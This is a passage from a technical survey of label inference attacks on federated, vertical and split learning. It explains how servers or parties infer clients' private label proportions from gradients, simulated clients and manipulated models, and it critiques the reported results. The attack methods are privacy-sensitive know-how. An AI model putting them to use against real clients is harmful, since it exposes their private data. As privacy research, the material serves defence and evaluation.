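With a single average, rounding gives 4, 2 and 1, so the attacker misses an example. The two averages per class give the right counts after rounding, but with a larger batch, a smaller error could make the counts wrong.

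Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Unveiling the Shadows* (2025), describes the attack more fully and extends the formula to label smoothing and focal loss. For label smoothing, Zhang replaces the targets of 1 and 0 with the smoothed values, assuming that the server knows them. The sign rule can fail under label smoothing, but this attack recovered every label in Zhang's tests on an untrained model. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies well, which multiplies the gradient by a factor that the attacker can estimate from $p_j^+$.

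Zhang's accuracy score is stricter than instance accuracy because it divides the number of correct labels by the combined size of the true and guessed lists, counting matched labels once. If an attacker gets 14 of 16 labels right, instance accuracy is 0.875 but Zhang's score is 14/18, or 0.78.

On untrained models, the attack scored 100% in five of six combinations of dataset, network and activation function, and 95% in the sixth. But the earlier attack in *Instance-wise Batch Label Restoration via Gradients in Federated Learning*, which Chen and Vikalo call iRLG, scored 100% in four of the six without auxiliary data. LLG scored much lower, but Zhang gave it dummy data instead of real auxiliary examples, so its scores do not show how LLG+ would have done.

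After one epoch (one pass over the training data) on CIFAR-10, the score was 90.5% for batches of 64 and 96.9% for batches of 1,024. This fits the earlier point that larger batches reduce chance errors. In another test, with 100 auxiliary examples per class, the score fell to 87% after two epochs and 70% after five. If the two lists are equally long, a score of 70% corresponds to an instance accuracy of about 82%.

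### Simulating several local steps

The equations for $S$ describe one training step, but under FedAvg every local step has its own table. The server can measure the first table on the shared model and the last on the model the client returns, but not those in between. Chen and Vikalo estimate the missing tables by simulating the client's training.

The server first fits a normal distribution to the model's output scores for each class. It runs its auxiliary examples of class $n$ through the model, records the scores before the softmax, and calculates their mean $\mu_n$ and covariance $\Sigma_n$. It then draws many random sets of scores from this distribution, applies the softmax to each, and averages the results to obtain row $n$ of $S$. Averaging the predictions directly would be simpler for a single step, but the fitted distribution is more useful over several steps because the server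 can imitate training by shifting its mean.

The simulation works as follows:

1. Average the first and last tables, and solve the equations for a first guess at the label counts.
2. Use the guess and the current table to calculate how much each bias should change in one step.
3. Convert the change in each bias into a change in the mean score for that class: $\Delta\mu_{n,j} = \Delta b_j \sum_l \bar e_l^{\,2}$, where $\bar e_l$ is the average of activation $l$. The server estimates $\bar e_l$ by dividing a weight's update by the matching bias's update.
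4. Shift the means, recalculate $S$, and return to step 2 until the simulation has covered all the local steps.
5. Compare the simulated final table with the one measured on the client's returned model. If the real model favours a class more than the simulated one does, raise the guess for that class, and run the simulation again.

Five rounds of correction were enough in the experiments. Chen and Vikalo use "local epoch" in their equations to mean a single batch, so their ten epochs are comparable to the ten batches used to test LLG+.

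The simulation is rough. The formula in step 3 shifts the scores by the same amount whatever an example's class, so it can account for a model's drift towards common labels but not its growing ability to tell classes apart. It also leaves out changes to the activations as the client trains the earlier layers.

### RLU against the earlier attacks

Chen and Vikalo compared RLU with LLG+, iRLG and ZLG+, the attack by Geng and colleagues. RLU, LLG+ and ZLG+ used the same auxiliary set of 100 examples per class, although RLU did almost as well with fewer examples. The table gives instance accuracy, in percent, on untrained networks with ReLU activations. Each cell lists the result for one local step, then for ten.

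| Dataset | LLG+ | ZLG+ | iRLG | RLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.4 / 93.4 | 90.6 / 64.4 | 100 / 99.7 | 100 / 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.1 / 87.5 | 98.2 / 86.6 | 97.9 / 71.7 | 100 / 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.2 / 94.8 | 94.3 / 92.9 | 99.2 / 90.2 | 100 / 98.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 93.8 / 92.1 | 66.6 / 72.3 | 99.5 / 93.7 | 100 / 97.6 |

With one local step, the gap between RLU and iRLG is at most about two percentage points, so an attacker gains little from auxiliary data while the model's predictions are still easy to guess. RLU's advantage is larger after ten steps on CIFAR-10, where iRLG drops to 72%. RLU also works with activation functions that can output negative values. With one of these, SELU, RLU recovered 90% of the labels on CIFAR-100 after ten steps, while LLG+ recovered 1%.

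The attacks also differed more on trained models. When the shared model had reached 90% training accuracy, RLU recovered 75.6% of the labels on SVHN, 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 72.6% on CIFAR-100, again with ten local steps. (The paper's text attributes these results to iRLG, but the differences it then reports make sense only if they are RLU's.) iRLG trailed by 16 to 24 percentage points and ZLG+ by 21 to 33. LLG+ beat both but was still well behind RLU.

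All four attacks became less accurate as the model improved. Chen and Vikalo attribute this to smaller gradients, which make the estimate more sensitive to noise. The equations for $S$ show why errors in the auxiliary data also distort the estimate more when the model is accurate. Suppose a model that classifies chest X-rays gives the wrong class an average probability of 0.02, for both healthy and pneumonia scans. In a batch that is half pneumonia, these errors balance and both bias gradients are zero. If the attacker estimates from auxiliary data that healthy scans get a pneumonia probability of 0.03 instead of 0.02, the estimated share of pneumonia becomes $0.03/(0.02 + 0.03)$, or 60%. For a weaker model that gives the wrong class an average probability of 0.30, the same 0.01 error would change the estimate only from 50% to 50.8%.

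RLU also accounts for training methods that weight gradients unequally. With momentum, for example, each step repeats part of the previous steps' movement, so early gradients count more than late ones. At a momentum weight of 0.9, the first of ten gradients counts about 6.5 times as much as the last. RLU multiplies each step's equation by that step's weight. On SVHN, it recovered 92% of the labels in this setting, compared with 11% for iRLG, 74% for LLG+ and 87% for ZLG+. To correct for the weighting, the server must know which training method and settings the clients use.

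### When clients encrypt the output layer

All these attacks need the gradient of the last layer. Clients could encrypt the whole update so that the server can combine updates without reading them, but this takes a lot of computation. Some systems save time by encrypting only the most sensitive parts, such as the output layer. *GDBR* describes an attack on such systems in which the server calculates the output layer's gradient from an unencrypted layer below it.

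Take one unit $k$ in a layer with inputs $x$ and weights $W_k$, so that its output is $z_k = W_k \cdot x$. Let $d_k$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient for the weights is $d_k x$, and multiplying it by the weights themselves gives

$$W_k \cdot \nabla W_k = d_k\,(W_k \cdot x) = d_k z_k .$$

The server knows $W_k$ from the shared model and $\nabla W_k$ from the unencrypted part of the update. Dividing their product by $z_k$ gives $d_k$. The server does not know $z_k$, which depends on the private input, so it estimates $z_k$ with the unit's average output on auxiliary data. If that output is positive, ReLU leaves it unchanged and the same $d_k$ applies to the input of the next layer.

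The server can then work upwards. In a fully connected layer with weight matrix $W$, the gradient for the inputs is $d_x = W^\top d_z$. Solving for the gradient of the outputs gives

$$d_z = (W W^\top)^{-1} W d_x .$$

Repeating this for each layer gives the gradient of the output scores, which is the bias gradient $g$ that the client tried to hide. The server then uses the same auxiliary data to estimate the average predictions $\hat p_i$, calculates $N_i = B(\hat p_i - g_i)$, and picks the nearest whole numbers that add up to the batch size $B$.

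The attack requires some control over the model. In the tests on ResNet, the server replaced a standard pooling layer (which averages each feature over the image) with a special convolution. In most of the experiments it also initialized the top layers with positive weights, although this helped only modestly. A server that alters the model goes beyond the honest-but-curious role, although the paper calls it semi-honest. The attack also works mainly in the first round, because the server no longer knows the top layers' parameters once the clients encrypt the updates to them. The first round does suit the method in one way, since it uses a single average prediction for all classes, which works best on an untrained model.

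With 1,000 auxiliary images spread evenly over the classes and private batches of 64, *GDBR* reports scores from 81% on digits to 95% on ImageNet for randomly drawn batches. These scores use the same strict measure as Zhang's. The paper gives no guessing baseline, which matters for the datasets with ten classes. On these datasets, the attack scored 81% to 83% on batches with a uniform class mix, but guessing an even spread would be almost perfect. Single-class batches are better evidence of leakage, because the attack scored 82% to 90% on them, while an even guess would score about 5%.

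The comparison with older attacks is less informative. ZLG and LLG need the output layer's gradient, which is hidden here, so the researchers ran them on a scrambled or partly masked version, and both did worse than GDBR. This shows that ZLG and LLG depend on the hidden gradient, but it doesn't show that GDBR would beat them if they had the full gradient.

More local training weakened GDBR on some tasks. At the highest of three learning rates, its score on house numbers fell from 73% after one local step to 17% after two and 11% after four, while its score on handwritten digits fell only from 83% to 66%. The attack also worked on a small vision transformer, with average scores of 54% to 70%, but these scores are hard to interpret without a guessing baseline.

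### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026), the server runs the copied model on the private examples themselves, which it reconstructs one at a time from the update. After recovering an input, the server runs it through the copy, tries every possible label, and keeps the one that best explains the remaining gradient. It then subtracts that example's contribution and moves on to the next input. This attack requires no auxiliary data, but it works only if the server can reconstruct the inputs.

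Public data was much less useful when Perifanis and Pavlidis tested a sketch classifier that had reached 97.5% accuracy before federated training began. The server had public drawings of the same ten classes and saw only the combined update after each client had taken one step. It recovered 87.5% of the label counts with one client but 75% with five or ten, which was worse than the 80% from guessing an even spread. As in their test with five sketches, the researchers had picked private drawings that were hard for the model, but had chosen the public ones at random. The model's average predictions on the public drawings were therefore a poor guide to its predictions on the private ones. The test combined a well-trained model with auxiliary data that differs from the private data, and the earlier attacks handle both badly.

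Average predictions can also reveal labels when clients send no gradients. In federated distillation, clients share their models' predictions on a public dataset instead of their updates. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) trained a model on a skewed part of CIFAR-10 and averaged its predictions over 500 images of each class. These averages partly reflected the skew in the training data. A server can therefore estimate a client's label proportions from its predictions. The attack averages these estimates over several rounds to make them more reliable.

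*EC-LDA* (2025) notes that most earlier label recovery attacks used image datasets, and studies models trained on graphs, such as networks of linked people or documents. *Fed-Listing*, which also uses graph data, trains shadow models on auxiliary data divided in different ways and collects their last-layer gradients in every round. A separate model then learns to predict label proportions from those gradients, so the attacker does not need a formula for how several local steps change the update.

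## Training simulated clients to infer a client's label proportions

The server can use a copy of the shared model to see how the model responds to each class before a client starts training. It can also train the copy on auxiliary data, as a client would. Since the server picks the labels, it knows which label mix led to which update, and it can use this to infer a real client's label mix from its update. Some attacks train one simulated client per class and look for the combination of their updates that comes closest to the real client's update. Others train many simulated clients with different label mixes, then train a separate model to predict the mix from an update.

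An attacker who simulates clients doesn't need a formula for the combined effect of many local training steps. Simulation also suits an attacker who wants the label proportions of a client's whole dataset rather than those of a single batch.

### Finding a client's most common class

In *PPA*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2022) tried to infer only which class a client has most or least of. For example, a competitor might want to know a shop's best-selling product.

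Their Preference Profiling Attack measures how much a client's model changes when it trains on more examples of a class. A model that has seen many dogs already classifies them well, so a few more dogs barely move its parameters. A class that it has rarely seen moves them further. For each class, the server retrains the client's model $\theta$ on auxiliary examples of that class alone, which gives new parameters $\theta'$. The model's sensitivity to the class is the sum of the absolute changes, divided by the learning rate $\alpha$:

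$$S = \sum \frac{|\theta - \theta'|}{\alpha} .$$

Zhou and colleagues tested classifiers for two kinds of digit, each trained on 6,000 images. The model's sensitivity to a class fell roughly linearly as that class's share of the training data rose from 10% to 90%.

The server trains shadow models on subsets of its auxiliary data with different label mixes and measures each model's sensitivity to each class. The majority class in each subset is known, so the server can train another model, the meta-classifier, to predict the majority class from the sensitivities.

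This simple version works less well in federated learning, because every client starts each round from a model that already reflects everyone's data. Zhou and colleagues therefore have the server send the victim an average of the victim's own model and a few others, chosen from clients that seem to have little of the victim's favourite class. The victim's next round of training then changes the model's sensitivity to that class more sharply, and the meta-classifier uses this change as its input. These adjustments raised the meta-classifier's accuracy from 43% to 85% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 66% to 81% on photographs of faces sorted by expression. A server that sends different models to different clients is no longer honest-but-curious, and Zhou and colleagues call it malicious.

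In the main test, with ten clients, the attack found the majority class 89% of the time on MNIST and 97% on CIFAR-10. The clients' skew is unclear because the paper gives the majority class 40% of the data and a lead of 50 percentage points over the next class, which is impossible. In a case study on the face photographs, the attack was right 88% of the time, but the most common expression made up two thirds of the client's data and the second most common only about 5%.

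More local training barely weakened the attack. Its average accuracy on four clients with face photographs was 88% after one local pass over the data and 87% after 20. Attacks that rely on the formula for a single step usually lose more accuracy.

### Fitting a mixture of single-class updates

Ramakrishna and Dán (2022), in *Inferring Class-Label Distribution in Federated Learning*, estimate the share of every class. They begin with a case in which the server needs no auxiliary data. If all the weights in the last layer are zero, the input has no effect on the scores, and the model makes the same prediction for every example. That prediction is $\sigma(b)$, the softmax of the biases, so the server knows the mean prediction exactly. If the client then takes one step on its whole dataset, its label proportions are

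$$p = \frac{\Delta b}{\eta} + \sigma(b) ,$$

where $\Delta b$ is the change in the biases and $\eta$ the learning rate. A server that chooses the initial model can set these weights to zero. In the tests, this recovered the proportions exactly, apart from rounding errors.

For ordinary training, Ramakrishna and Dán propose four estimators. One keeps using $\sigma(b)$ as the mean prediction and needs no auxiliary data. The other three train a separate copy of the shared model on auxiliary examples of each class. In the most direct version, training on class $c$ alone changes the biases by $\Delta b_c$, and the server assumes that the client's update is an average of these changes, weighted by the client's label proportions:

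$$\Delta b \approx \sum_c p_c\, \Delta b_c .$$

The server solves this for $p$. The other versions use the last layer's weights, or the copies' average predictions during training, in a similar way.

For a single step on the whole dataset, the average would be exact if the auxiliary examples matched the private ones. Over several steps it is only an approximation, because a copy trained only on dogs soon predicts "dog" for everything, unlike a model trained on a client's mixed data.

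Ramakrishna and Dán scored the estimators by squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the true and estimated shares. They drew each client's label mix uniformly from all possible mixes. For such clients and $C$ classes, guessing equal shares has an expected squared error of $(C-1)/(C(C+1))$, which gives a baseline for their results after 20 rounds:

| Dataset | Guessing equal shares | Without auxiliary data | Best estimator with auxiliary data |
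|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (2 classes) | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.071 |
| MNIST (10) | 0.082 | 0.204 | 0.135 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

Auxiliary data helped a lot on CIFAR-10 but made the census estimates worse. On MNIST, the version that uses the weights beat guessing in the first round, with an error of 0.052, but then became less accurate, and every estimator ended up worse than guessing. The paper's conclusion that estimates improve as training goes on therefore holds for three of the four datasets.

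The estimate can also be wrong when a client trains for more steps than the simulated clients. Suppose a client's true proportions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but it takes three times as many steps. The fitted values might then be 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Dividing them by their total would recover the true proportions, but Ramakrishna and Dán instead choose the closest valid set of proportions, which here is 0.95, 0.05 and 0. Ma and colleagues similarly criticize earlier attacks because the size of an update depends on how much data a client has, which the server may not know.

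The attack estimates the label proportions in the data a client trains on, which may differ from those in the data it holds. When clients in the census test repeated examples of their rarer class until both classes were equally common, every estimator put each class's share at about 50%.

### Decaf: removing absent classes first

Dai, Zhou and Fu (2024), in *Decaf*, also fit a mixture of single-class updates, but they first remove the classes that the client does not have. They solve the scale problem by dividing by the total. The attack uses the weights of the last layer and works as follows:

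1. Mark a class as absent if none of its weights increased during the client's training.
2. For each remaining class, train a copy of the shared model on auxiliary examples of that class alone and record the change in the last layer. These changes are the "gradient bases".
3. Train one more copy on an even mixture of the remaining classes and record its change too.
4. Find the non-negative coefficients with which the recorded changes best reproduce the client's update. Call them $a_c$ for the single-class changes and $u$ for the even mixture.
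5. Calculate the share of each remaining class as

$$r_c = \frac{a_c + u}{\sum_j (a_j + u)} .$$

Step 1 is a version of the sign rule, so it can wrongly mark a class as absent if the model already predicts that class too often. Dai and colleagues claim to prove that the attack always identifies absent classes correctly, but their proof does not rule out this mistake. The mistake did not occur in their experiments, even for a class that made up only 1% of a client's data.

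Step 3 includes the even mixture because a client with mixed data trains differently from one with a single class. Without it, the attack wrongly gave many classes a share of zero. However, the mixture adds the same amount, $u$, to every remaining class, which pulls the estimates towards equal shares. In a test on facial expressions, one client had shares of 5%, 14% and 12% for three of these classes, and Decaf estimated 10.56% for all three.

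Decaf's estimates were also too close to equal shares for a CIFAR-10 client that had only three classes. The true shares were 40%, 10% and 50%, and Decaf estimated 37%, 25% and 38%. The L1 distance is 0.31, compared with 0.47 for an attacker who knows which classes are present and guesses equal shares. According to the paper's abstract, the largest error for any class stays below five percentage points when a client has all the classes. But in the CIFAR-10 results, Decaf estimated a class at less than 16% for one such client when its true share was 24%.

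Dai and colleagues compare Decaf with random guesses, which are easier to beat than a guess of equal shares. With ResNet18, a deeper network than in the main tests, Decaf's L1 distance for one skewed client was 0.40, compared with 0.59 for random guesses. A guess of equal shares would have been slightly more accurate than Decaf. For another client the attack was clearly useful, with a distance of 0.23 compared with 0.37 for equal shares.

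Decaf was most accurate around the third round. Before that, the randomly initialised model made the updates erratic, and afterwards the shared model fitted everyone's data better, so each client changed it less. This may also explain why Ramakrishna and Dán's results on MNIST differed from the rest. Digits are easy to learn, so after 20 rounds the model may have passed the stage when updates reveal the most about a client's labels, while the models for harder image tasks were still approaching it.

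### Learning the map from simulated clients

A weighted average of single-class updates does not capture how classes interact during training. In *LDIA*, Gu and Bai (2023) instead train a neural network to predict label proportions from changes in the output layer. According to *EC-LDA*, the server uses auxiliary data to produce the updates that this network learns from.

Ma and colleagues also train a neural network, but its input is the accuracy of a client's model on each class. A model usually does worse on new examples of a class if it had few to learn from. Accuracy is also less sensitive to noise than individual parameters are, which matters if clients add noise to hide their updates.

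The attack starts by estimating how many examples the victim client has. Ma and colleagues report that clients with more data tend to produce gradients with a larger norm (overall length), based on tests with 200 to 2,000 examples. The server trains a simulated client and compares its gradient norm with the victim's. It doubles the simulated client's data if that client's norm is too small and halves the data if the norm is too large. The search ends when the two norms differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

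The paper calls this step a binary search, but the procedure never narrows the range. Starting from 1,000 examples, it can try 2,000 and 4,000 but not 3,000, and with a tight tolerance it could switch between those two forever. The step also conflicts with the paper's formula for the expected squared norm, which adds the noise to the true gradient. By that formula, small datasets should have larger norms because their gradients are noisier. The norm also depends on the label mix, which the server does not yet know. Ma and colleagues do not report how accurate the size estimates were.

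Next, the server builds many simulated clients of about the estimated size, with label mixes that range from nearly even to heavily skewed. In each round, the simulated clients start from the latest shared model and train on auxiliary data, but the server leaves their updates out of the average. It then tests each simulated client's model and records its accuracy on each class. After $E$ rounds with $C$ classes, each simulated client has an $E \times C$ table of accuracies.

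These tables, together with the known label proportions, are the training data for a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time. After reading round $t$, the LSTM produces a list of numbers $h_t$ that summarises the sequence so far. An attention layer then scores each round and turns the scores into weights:

$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W h_t + b), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)} .$$

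The model learns $v$, $W$ and $b$ during training, so it can give more weight to rounds that help the prediction. A final layer converts the weighted sum $\sum_t a_t h_t$ into label proportions.

During the attack, the server tests the victim's model on public data after each round, builds the same kind of table and gives it to the LSTM. The server needs access to the victim's individual model over many rounds, whereas Decaf can work from a single round.

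### How accurate the learned map was

Ma and colleagues built 1,200 simulated clients with 3,000 to 5,000 examples each. They used 900 to train the LSTM and the other 300 as victims. The table gives L1 distances for Decaf and their own attack. In the "nearly even" rows, each class's count was within 10% of an equal share. In the other rows, a Dirichlet distribution set the label mix.

| Dataset | Label mix | Decaf | LSTM attack |
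|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nearly even | 0.037 | 0.044 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Nearly even | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| AG-News (news articles) | Nearly even | 0.049 | 0.063 |
| MNIST | $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.092 | 0.081 |
| Fashion-MNIST | $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.085 | 0.063 |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.414 | 0.097 |
| AG-News | $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.152 | 0.060 |

When the labels are nearly even, Decaf has a lower L1 distance than the new attack on MNIST and AG-News, contrary to the paper's claim that the new attack outperforms the others on every measure. The difference hardly matters, because neither attack learned much about these clients. Guessing equal shares would give an L1 distance between 0.04 and 0.05 if the counts were spread uniformly over the allowed range.

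On skewed clients, the LSTM attack did better by L1 distance in every test, including those with larger $\alpha$. On FER2013 at $\alpha = 0.5$, its distance was 0.097, which means the estimate put about 5% of the examples in the wrong class. This is a serious leak, because guessing equal proportions for every class would give a distance of about 0.9 if $\alpha = 0.5$ applies to each class.

Ma and colleagues write that their attack reduces the L1 distance by an order of magnitude. On skewed clients, the reduction was 1.1-fold to 4.3-fold compared with Decaf. The reduction was larger compared with Ramakrishna and Dán's method, which had distances of 0.21 to 0.58. The Preference Profiling Attack did much worse still on most datasets, but it is a poor comparison because Zhou and colleagues designed it to find the most or least common classes, not all the proportions.

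The gap with Decaf is largest on FER2013, but this may be partly due to the experimental set-up. When Dai and colleagues tested Decaf on FER2013 with different clients and their own simple network, its L1 distance never exceeded 0.28.

### The test with privacy noise

Under local differential privacy, each client adds random noise before it sends anything. The privacy budget $\epsilon$ controls the amount, and a smaller budget means more noise. A server that knows $\epsilon$ can add matching noise to its simulated clients, so that the LSTM learns from similarly noisy models. Ma and colleagues report these results for their attack:

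| Privacy budget $\epsilon$ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 0.261 | 0.165 | 0.148 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| Accuracy of the client's model | 50.5% | 77.3% | 85.7% | 87.8% | 88.6% |

Lowering the budget from 40 to 2 cost the client 11 percentage points of accuracy, but the share of examples that the attack put in the wrong class rose only from about 6% to 8%. At a budget of 1, that share reached 13%, and the model was right only half the time. (The paper's text gives slightly lower L1 distances than its table for budgets of 1 and 5.)

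In this test, noise that left the model usable did little to stop the attack. However, the paper does not name the dataset or report a baseline for guessing. Without these, it is hard to tell how much of the attack's remaining accuracy at a budget of 1 came from the client's updates and how much from the range of label mixes in the LSTM's training data.

### Simulated and real clients from the same dataset

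All of these attacks assume that real clients respond to training as simulated ones do. The experiments made this assumption easy to meet. Dai and colleagues' server needed as few as 20 auxiliary images, but these came from the same 60,000 training images of clothing as the clients' data. Zhou and colleagues gave their server examples that no client had, but these apparently also came from the same datasets as the clients' data.

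Ramakrishna and Dán suggest that a server could use public or synthetic data, but they name no datasets beyond the four that supplied their clients. They expect the estimates to get worse as the auxiliary examples look less like the private ones, but they did not test this.

Ma and colleagues assume that the server collects its own examples from the real world. But the 300 victims in their tests were also simulated clients, built the same way as the 900 that trained the LSTM, so the two groups had the same range of dataset sizes, the same kinds of label mix, and similar examples.

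The victims may even have shared many images with the clients used to train the LSTM. The paper does not mention setting aside separate images for the victims. Giving 1,200 clients about 4,000 images each takes 4.8 million images, and MNIST has only 70,000, so if the researchers drew all the clients' data from one pool, much of each victim's data also appeared in the training clients' data.

Feature shift could be a particular problem for this attack because it estimates a class's share from the model's accuracy on public examples. Suppose a children's hospital trains its model on many scans that show pneumonia, but the public scans are of adults. The model may miss pneumonia in the public scans, so an LSTM that has learned to associate low accuracy with rare classes would probably underestimate the hospital's share of pneumonia scans.

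### Graph models and unlearning

Some attacks need no real auxiliary data, which avoids the problem of mismatch. *EC-LDA* describes one for graph neural networks, which combine the features of each node, such as a person or document, with those of its neighbours. The attack builds on Geng and colleagues' formula, which assumes that the activations have about the same total for every example. In a graph model, combining features from neighbours makes these totals vary more, and the variation grows with the number of graph layers.

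To deal with this, the server scales down all the model's parameters before an attack round until their overall norm is at most 0.01, then sends the result to the clients. The activations become small and nearly uniform, and the scores approach zero, so the model initially predicts all classes about equally, whatever the input. This is close to Ramakrishna and Dán's case of zero weights, which is why the server can estimate the predictions with 1,000 random dummy nodes instead of real ones. After the round, the server discards the result and restores the saved model.

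On six graph datasets, with five local passes, the estimated and true label proportions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999, where 1 means identical proportions. When clients trained models to predict links between nodes, the attack also estimated the shares of real and false links perfectly, but the two were equally common, so guessing half and half would have done as well. Adding noise to the gradients barely affected the attack, because much of the noise cancelled out when the server summed the weight gradients for each class. Adding noise to the labels did protect clients, because the server then recovered the proportions of the noisy labels.

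The drawback is that the server has to manipulate the model. A client might notice that the parameters have suddenly shrunk, a risk *EC-LDA* acknowledges. *LPIA* (Bai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also attacks graph models, but it tries to identify only a client's most or least common label.

*Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a client withdraws some of its data. In federated unlearning, the server and clients adjust the model so that it no longer reflects the withdrawn examples. The server can compare the client's model and the shared model before and after this adjustment, then look for classes whose output weights changed by an unusually large amount. The attack, called ULIA, needs no auxiliary data. It reveals which classes the client withdrew, but not in what proportions.

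Wang and colleagues measured success by dividing the number of correctly identified classes by the number of classes in the true and guessed sets combined. When clients had similar label mixes and the server knew how many classes to look for, ULIA scored 78% to 100% if a client withdrew a tenth of its data. It scored 100% if a client withdrew whole classes or left entirely. When clients had skewed label mixes, scores ranged from 59% to 96%.

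The results for a server that does not know the number of classes are harder to accept. ULIA then selects every class whose change is more than two standard deviations above the average. Both datasets have ten classes, and among ten numbers at most one can be that far above the average. If a client withdrew three classes, the rule as described could therefore find at most one of them, so its score could not exceed 33%. The paper reports scores of 69% to 100%.

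## Attacks by parties who see only part of the training

The server in ordinary federated learning holds the whole model and can run a copy of it on any data. In vertical federated learning and split learning, the attacker usually holds only the lower layers. In federated distillation, the server may see only the predictions of a client's model. These attackers can't run a copy of the whole model, so they use auxiliary data differently or try to do without it.

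### How the parties divide the model

Suppose a car rental company wants to predict which customers will commit traffic violations. It has the labels from past customers but knows little else about them, while a bank has useful financial data on the same people. The two match their records, so that both know which rows refer to the same person, and then repeat these steps for each batch of customers:

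1. Each party runs its own features through its own network, the bottom model, and sends the outputs to the label holder.
2. The label holder combines the outputs, runs them through a top model, and computes the loss from the labels.
3. The label holder updates the top model and sends each party the gradient of the loss with respect to that party's outputs.
4. Each party uses this gradient to update its bottom model.

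The cut layer is where the bottom and top models meet. Split learning divides a network in the same way, often with one party holding all the features. In another version, a client keeps the labels and both ends of the network, and a server trains the middle.

Unlike an attacking server in ordinary federated learning, the bank already has features for every customer, so it wants each person's label, not just the label counts. It also often receives a separate gradient for each person, although some systems return only one for the whole batch.

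### When the gradient gives the label away

Some vertical systems have no top model. The label holder adds the parties' scores for each class and applies the softmax to the totals. If party $k$ gives class $i$ a score of $z_i^{k}$, the total is $z_i = \sum_k z_i^{k}$. Raising one party's score raises the total by the same amount, so the party receives the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i^{k}} = p_i - y_i .$$

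This is the formula for a single example, so the only negative entry identifies the label. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, call this the direct attack. It recovered every training label on all six of their datasets without auxiliary data. Their derivation computes $p_i$ from the attacker's scores alone instead of the totals, but the signs are the same. The attack doesn't work on new customers, because the label holder sends no gradients after training.

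A top model prevents this. Suppose it has a single layer, with weight $W_{i,m}$ from the attacker's output $a_m$ to class $i$. The attacker then receives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_m} = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\, W_{i,m} .$$

Each entry now mixes the values for all the classes. The attacker doesn't know the weights, which can be positive or negative, so the signs no longer identify the label. The attacker also has only the lower part of the model, so it can't run auxiliary examples through the whole model to estimate an average-prediction table.

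### Completing the model with a few labels

Fu and colleagues' main attack replaces the missing top model. The attacker takes part in training as normal and keeps its bottom model. It then adds new layers with random weights to make a complete classifier, which it trains on a few labelled examples and its many unlabelled ones. This classifier is partly a shadow model, because the added layers imitate the real top model. Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy the few labels it needs from its own employees.

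The unlabelled examples matter because a few dozen labels are not enough to train a large network. For images and tables, the attack uses a semi-supervised method called MixMatch. The classifier predicts a class for each unlabelled example, and MixMatch makes the prediction more confident:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}} .$$

The experiments use $T = 0.8$, which changes probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.62 and 0.38. MixMatch uses these as provisional labels, blends pairs of examples and their labels, and trains the classifier on the blends.

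The table shows results for two parties. The scores are accuracies, except for the breast tissue images, which are scored by F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Training examples | Attack on training data | Attack on new data | Full joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 50,000 | 80% | 63% | 83% |
| Breast tissue (cancer or not) | 70 | 69,181 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
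| Criteo (clicks on advertisements) | 100 | 80,000 | 68% | 68% | 71% |

On CIFAR-10, where each party held half of every image, the attack was 17 percentage points more accurate on the training images than on new ones. This suggests that the bottom model had partly memorised the training labels. On the other two datasets there was almost no gap.

The attack reached 66% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images with only ten labels, one per class, and 85% with 320. To check whether the joint training mattered, Fu and colleagues repeated the attack with an untrained bottom model. Accuracy fell to 12% with ten labels and 17% with 40.

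This comparison probably overstates how much the attacker learned from the joint training, because Fu and colleagues left out the image flips and crops that normally help MixMatch. *LEA* cites a clustering method that groups CIFAR-10 images with 79% accuracy without labels. That method uses whole images rather than halves, but it shows that an attacker may be able to recover much of the class structure from its own data.

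The 40 labels for CIFAR-10 are 0.08% of the training set. *LADSG* (2025), a paper on defences, gives this share as an example of what researchers typically let the attacker have. With so few examples, the imitation top model can memorise them instead of learning to generalise. According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), an attack called SDAR counters memorisation by flipping some labels at random.

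### The active version

Fu and colleagues also describe an attacker who interferes with training by enlarging the updates to their own bottom model, so that its outputs become useful sooner and the top model comes to rely on them. Simply raising the learning rate could make training unstable, so the attacker adjusts the step for each parameter separately, enlarging it while the parameter keeps moving in one direction and shrinking it when the direction reverses.

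This raised accuracy on the training data from 80% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 72% to 78% on CINIC-10, a larger set with the same ten classes. Accuracy rose by only half a percentage point on Criteo. The joint model's own accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points, so the label holder would probably not notice.

The attack weakens as more parties split the features among themselves. On the breast tissue images, the active version scored above 0.70 with up to eight parties but only 0.64 with ten. The attacker could make up for this by adding features that other parties also held, which raised the score to 0.76. Such overlap is plausible in practice, since a bank and another financial company might both know a customer's income.

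### Clustering gradients from the cut layer

An attacker may not need to infer a label from each gradient separately if it can group the gradients by class. Examples of the same class tend to push the model in similar directions. *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning* (Liu and Lyu, 2022) describes an attack based on this similarity.

Take two examples with correct classes $c$ and $c'$, and write $r = p - y$ and $r' = p' - y'$ for the gradients of their scores. Then

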